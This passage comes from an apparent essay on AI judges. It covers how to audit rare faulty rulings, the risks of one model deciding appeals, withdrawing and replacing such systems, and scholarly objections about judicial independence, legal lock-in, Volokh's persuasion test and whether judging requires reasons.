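or about 90%. If the system decides a million cases a year, the fault harms 100 people, and the auditors will probably report that they found nothing. To reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, they would have to read about 30,000 rulings. Even that assumes that they recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, a sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of missing it.

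Targeted review can do far better. If all 100 bad rulings came from the 2,000 cases a year in which a party's filing was translated, one in 20 of those rulings would be faulty. Reading 100 of them would then almost certainly uncover the problem.

| Rulings sampled | Number read | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| All rulings | 1,000 | 90% |
| All rulings | 30,000 | 5% |
| Translated filings only | 100 | Under 1% |

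It is hard to know which rulings to audit. Auditors could start with complaints, filings unlike those in the training data, and cases where a second system disagrees. They should also sample some rulings at random, because a targeted review of the wrong category will miss the fault no matter how many rulings it includes. They should work quickly, since a rare fault may become common once lawyers discover that a certain phrase wins cases and start using it.

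Auditors would also need to publish what they found. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) describes calls for more information about the likelihood and severity of errors in legal AI. For an AI judge, useful information would include the number of errors of each kind and the version of the model that made them.

### When the same model hears the appeal

Appeals correct errors because somebody else looks at the case. Suppose trial judges decide 5% of cases wrongly, every wronged party appeals, and the appeals court fails to correct a fifth of the errors. Wrong results then fall to 1%. If one AI model decides both the trials and the appeals, it may correct errors caused by random variation in its output. But errors that come from its training will probably recur, so most of the 5% could remain.

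Relying on one model also removes the warning that courts now get from disagreement between judges. When two courts read a statute differently, lawyers notice and a higher court can settle the matter. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new nation in which a single machine, Judge.AI, replaces every judge. He argues that textualists should welcome it because predictability is their only guiding aim and the machine would be far more predictable than any present legal system. But a machine that misread a statute the same way every time would also be perfectly predictable, and no dissenting court would draw attention to the mistake.

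Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defence in depth, which means surrounding an AI component with several different checks, some much simpler than the component. A court could use an ordinary program to confirm that every cited case exists and that no award exceeds the legal maximum. A model from another developer could review the reasoning, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Human judges should still hear appeals, at least on disputed points of law, because their errors are less likely to match the machine's.

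Appeals courts also need to know what the AI did. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, commented on a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI for some of his work in a case about Texas election law. The appeals judges were not certain that he meant the case they were reviewing, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). A court record should show whether AI was used in the case, and include the model's version, the instructions it received and the text it produced.

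### Overriding and withdrawing the system

While AI only assists, the human judge can reject its advice, but this check works only if judges question what they read. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, warn that judges who use language models without guidance risk relying on them uncritically. One of their examples is a federal appeals judge who consulted language models on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for such work in judges' chambers. Nielsen and colleagues think better interfaces could make judges more likely to question the output. A court could also require judges to record a provisional view before they see the AI's.

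A court can withdraw an unreliable AI judge much more easily than a government can remove a human one. Many countries make human judges hard to remove so that politicians cannot dismiss those whose rulings they dislike. Easy removal protects against an unreliable AI judge, but whoever can switch it off may also be able to replace it with a more compliant one. It would therefore be wise to set the grounds for withdrawal in advance, such as an error rate above a published limit, and to let the courts apply them.

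Withdrawing a faulty AI judge does not help people who have already lost their cases. When a human judge leaves office in disgrace, nobody can easily work out which of her rulings were wrong. With an AI judge, technicians could rerun the stored case files through a corrected version and find every case where the result changed. The courts would then have to decide which cases to reopen, possibly thousands at once.

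Britain's Horizon scandal shows how long correction can take if nobody plans for it. Courts relied on figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system, to convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices, and many waited well over a decade to clear their names. Bloomfield and Rushby list Horizon among system failures, in which the damage comes from how the parts of a larger system interact. They say that such failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. Horizon only kept accounts, and prosecutors and courts turned its errors into convictions. Assurance for an AI judge would also have to cover the clerks who enter the data and the officials who enforce its rulings.

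A court can withdraw an AI judge only if someone else can take over its work. If the system decides 90% of cases and the court has kept just enough human judges for the other 10%, switching it off would multiply their workload by ten. The court would be under strong pressure to keep using a system it knew was faulty. Retaining spare judges would be expensive, but they could decide a random share of ordinary cases, which would keep them in practice and continually give auditors human decisions to compare with the system's.

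## Would an aligned AI judge be acceptable?

Some critics would not want an AI judge to decide cases even if it pursued exactly the goals the legal system had settled on and auditors could find and fix any fault. If they are right, alignment may be necessary but is not enough to make an AI judge acceptable. Other objections apply only to the AI systems that existed when the objections were made, and better engineering could resolve them. An objection could also show that alignment is the wrong way to think about AI judges.

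### How courts could lose their independence

Winter himself made one of the more serious objections in 2022. He feared that AAJI would weaken the courts against the other branches of government, however well it decided cases. His argument has five steps:

1. AAJI replaces more and more human judges.
2. The courts lose democratic legitimacy.
3. Legislatures write more specific laws, which leave the courts less discretion.
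4. Power moves from the courts to the legislature.
5. The AI judge becomes less independent.

The result would matter because authoritarian governments tend to prefer weak courts, and because independent courts protect minorities from majorities.

Winter asserts the loss of legitimacy without arguing for it, but the claim needs an argument because most judges don't owe their legitimacy to voters. As Winter notes, the United States is the only country that directly elects a significant share of its judges. Elsewhere, a judge's authority comes mainly from lawful appointment and public trust, and a legislature could lawfully appoint a machine.

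Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, describes a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But the source of the data mattered far more to them than who or what decided, and either notifying people or adding human oversight removed the effect of automation. People may therefore see an AI judge as less legitimate, but a court might be able to prevent much of that loss.

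Winter acknowledges that he is assuming legislatures would then narrow judicial discretion, but he suggests why they might. Voters who dislike a ruling may blame the legislature for a badly designed law or a biased machine, and even parties that value independent courts may give in to the pressure. For example, if an AI judge evicts the tenant whose bank failed, her neighbours may complain to their representative, who adds an exception to the statute. That looks like democracy working well, but the same pressure could remove protections from unpopular people, such as defendants accused of terrible crimes.

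Legislatures could not narrow discretion indefinitely. They cannot foresee every case, and where courts can strike down statutes, an ordinary statute cannot remove the courts' discretion over constitutional rights. Less discretion also does not always mean less independence, because a court that applies very detailed rules is still independent if nobody tells it how to decide a particular case.

A government could threaten independence more directly by controlling the system's training. Alignment would make this easier, because a machine that reliably pursues its controllers' goals is ideal for a government that wants obedient courts. However, Winter cites work suggesting that judicial independence in China may have increased partly because of judicial AI, and he calls the eventual outcome highly uncertain. His argument does not undermine the alignment framing, but it shows that alignment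 is not sufficient, because independence depends on who controls the judge as well as how the judge behaves.

### A smaller legal community

The legal scholar Michaels, whose 2019 article Winter discusses, also expects AI judges to upset the balance of power, but for a different reason. He thinks society pays attention to law largely because judges, lawyers and law professors work on it. If machines replaced judges, this community would probably shrink, and he finds it hard to imagine any public response to abuses of authority in that case. People would also have little reason to construct good legal arguments that could not affect the result.

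Winter replies that people could turn their attention to lawmaking. Much of that attention now goes to unusual, politicised cases of little lasting importance. With AAJI, people could concentrate on general rules and their trade-offs, such as how much crime a stricter bail policy prevents, and hold the legislature responsible. He adds that AI advocates could argue for each side before the AI judge.

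This reply is too hopeful. Many people find out what a rule does through individual cases. The eviction statute may sound reasonable until people hear about the tenant whose bank failed. AI advocates might keep the quality of argument high, but they would not keep people interested. Even Volokh (2019), who supports AI judges in principle, notes in *Chief Justice Robots* that if AI replaced all junior lawyers, decades later there might be nobody left to edit its legal work.

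Michaels's objection would hold even if every ruling were correct, so it too concerns whether alignment is sufficient. It also matters for assurance, because audits and appeals require people who know the law well enough to recognise a mistake.

### Changing norms and lock-in

Crootof doubted that AI could keep up with changing social norms, partly because the AI of 2019 did well only in narrow settings such as chess and performed badly in new situations. She allowed that a breakthrough in machine intelligence could change this. Her argument about "technological–legal lock-in", however, does not depend on AI being weak.

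Lock-in happens when people translate a legal rule into software and the rule becomes harder to change. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated speed limit enforcement. For the same driving, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued about 498 tickets on average, and programs written to follow its intent issued 1.5. If a city adopted either version, that interpretation of the law could apply to its drivers for years, and few of them would know that someone had chosen it.

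Common law courts revise rules gradually, as judges meet new cases and new judges replace old ones. An AI judge trained on past rulings changes only when somebody updates it, and bureaucratic inertia, tight budgets and lobbying can delay an update. Human supervision may not help much, because supervisors usually expect to override a program only in exceptional cases, but when social norms change, its ordinary results become unfair. Crootof was writing mainly about courts that combine humans and AI, but she thinks the worry applies at least as strongly to AI judges working alone.

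Crootof accepts that some lock-in is useful, since societies adopt constitutions that are hard to amend. Scheduled updates are the best reply to harmful lock-in. She reports that Volokh proposed replacing AI judges every three years to keep up with changing attitudes about legal values. That could be faster than waiting for human judges to retire.

Replacing an AI judge with a new model would keep the law from stagnating, but it would concentrate the power to change the law. Hundreds of human judges, appointed at different times by different governments, now develop the law case by case. A new model could change it in every courtroom on the same day. The risk of locking in an AI judge's values is therefore an objection to aligning it only once. Designers can specify when and how its goals should change, but a society still has to decide who may change them.

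### Volokh's persuasion test

Volokh would accept or reject an AI judge based on its opinions, not on how it produces them. He proposes the "Modified John Henry Test", named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human judges would write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of ten experts, perhaps retired judges, would read them without knowing which came from the program. The program would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average human judge's did.

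Volokh chose persuasion as the test because people disagree about which rulings are correct, fair or wise. If an opinion persuades an evaluator, she has concluded that the result is right, whatever theory of law she holds. An AI judge could similarly draft the best opinion for each possible result and issue the one it rated most persuasive. Volokh wants to test findings of fact differently, using recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth. He would introduce AI in stages, first to draft opinions and later to decide arbitrations where both sides agree to it. He thinks full AI judges would generally require constitutional amendments.

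The test usefully compares AI with ordinary judges instead of perfect ones. But persuasiveness is a proxy for good judging, and developers would have a strong incentive to train for it. Volokh answers that retired judges have decades of experience resisting manipulation, but that experience is with human lawyers. As a program gets better at arguing for either side, its success in persuading the panel becomes weaker evidence of which side should win.

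Ten cases are also far too few. A program that makes a serious error in 5% of cases has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of making none in the test. A court could use a larger version of the test as a minimum requirement, but passing would not be enough to show that the AI judge was acceptable. Volokh concedes that if the public does not accept AI judging as legitimate, that may be reason enough to reject it, even if the public's views are irrational.

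### Whether a judge must decide for reasons

Paar opposes AI judges, arguing that judging takes social skills to find facts, legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify the result. In Paar's view, an opinion counts as judicial reasoning only if it comes from that process. In Paar's example, residents of a small town sue a chemical company over polluted groundwater and cancer. The judge has to handle distressed families and scientists who disagree, then explain whom she believed and why. Paar thinks AI lacks the understanding this requires, and that more data and computing power will probably never supply it, because AI is structurally incompatible with judging.

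Part of Paar's objection concerns ability, which experiments can test. Volokh's test for fact-finding could show whether a system recognises lies better than human judges, who are not very good at it. Predictions about what AI will never do also deserve caution. In 2019 Volokh accepted that programs might never write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity, but judges in Los Angeles now use a program to draft tentative rulings. The objection about ability applies mainly to present systems. The rest of Paar's objection is that judging must involve human-like understanding, however good the results are. That would make alignment insufficient, but Paar accepts that societies could choose a different conception of the judge.

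Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes the stronger argument because he assumes the machine's results are perfect. He imagines a Martian who can predict every word a human judge would write from the positions of physical particles, and a "syntax monster" that can do the same from patterns in existing texts. Suppose the monster replaces the judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the only truthful answer is that certain patterns of characters occur in certain texts. That gives Tom no reason to pay, and Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave.

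The monster could replace an economist, because a forecast only has to be accurate. A judge's decision also needs a rationale, meaning a basis that is at least an attempt to justify the result. Afrouzi assumes that all relevant AI, now and in future, works by correlation, so an AI judge would always lack a rationale. It could write an excellent opinion, but the opinion would not be the basis of its ruling. He allows that engineers may make machines behave in morally justifiable ways. His objection is that alignment, at least of behaviour, would not be enough to make an AI judge acceptable.

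Volokh replies, much as Winter does, that human judges are opaque too, so courts should ask only for persuasive supporting reasons. Afrouzi makes the good counterpoint that in many cases no result is clearly right beforehand, and a ruling is right partly because it came from a fair process of weighing reasons. If a machine skips that process, a justification written afterwards does not replace it.

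The weaker part of Afrouzi's argument is his assumption about AI. He accepts that human reasoning arises from brain processes that are not themselves reasons, but denies that a machine's reasoning could arise from statistics in the same way. He thinks algorithms reduce to electronic processes, while human thought does not reduce to brain activity. Most of his argument depends on this difference, which philosophers of mind dispute. In the false-date test of a model's written reasoning, if the ruling changes when the date does, the ruling seems to rest partly on the date. Afrouzi could call this one more correlation, but he would then have to explain why a similar dependence counts as reasoning in a human judge.

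Juries are another difficulty, since they decide serious cases without giving reasons. Afrouzi calls this objection powerful. He suggests that each juror may still have her own reasons for her vote, or that juries decide only facts, but he admits he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

He also exempts traffic lights because he thinks the law, not the light, orders drivers to stop. A legislature might try to exploit that exemption by passing a law that tenants owe whatever a certain program calculates. The demand for payment would then come from the statute, but the AI judge would become a tool of the legislature, which is close to what Winter feared.

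### Whether public values would stay fixed

Building a legal system's settled values into an AI judge is harder if AI judges change what people want from courts. According to Crootof, Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman expect this to happen. They distinguish equitable justice, which values discretion, mercy and attention to the individual, from codified justice, which values standardisation and measurable results. AI suits codified justice better, so they think the public will come to expect it as courts use more AI.

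Several pressures could reinforce the shift. Companies that sell AI judges have an incentive to publicise the biases of human judges. Talented lawyers may lose interest in becoming judges if the job looks like applying rules mechanically, and the judges who remain may use their discretion less often.

Suppose a strict AI judge evicts the tenant in its first year, and most people think the ruling unjust. Twenty years later, people who have grown up with such rulings may feel that late payment justifies eviction, whatever the bank did. In a survey, the same program would then look better aligned with public values, but only because those values had moved towards its rulings.

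This objection challenges the framing itself, at least in its simplest form, which treats values as fixed before AI judges are introduced. The objection does not depend on the shift being bad. Discretion leaves room for prejudice as well as mercy, and a public that came to prefer codified justice might have good reasons. The direction of the shift is also uncertain. Posner and Saran's failure to make GPT-4o respond to sympathy fits the prediction, but it is evidence from only one model. Cheap AI could even make courts more equitable, since an AI judge might have time to examine every tenant's circumstances, which human judges rarely do.

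Whichever way values moved, designers who kept the AI judge to the values people held when it was installed would create the lock-in that Crootof warns about. If they instead updated it to follow public opinion, it would follow opinions that its own rulings had helped to form. Re and Solow-Niederman suggest "equity-preserving code" to protect equitable justice from erosion. This would also lock in a value, though doing so is perhaps sensible.

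If the human judges a court keeps as backups for the AI system had full discretion, they could also give the public continuing experience of equitable justice. People could then compare it with the AI judge's rulings before deciding which they preferred.
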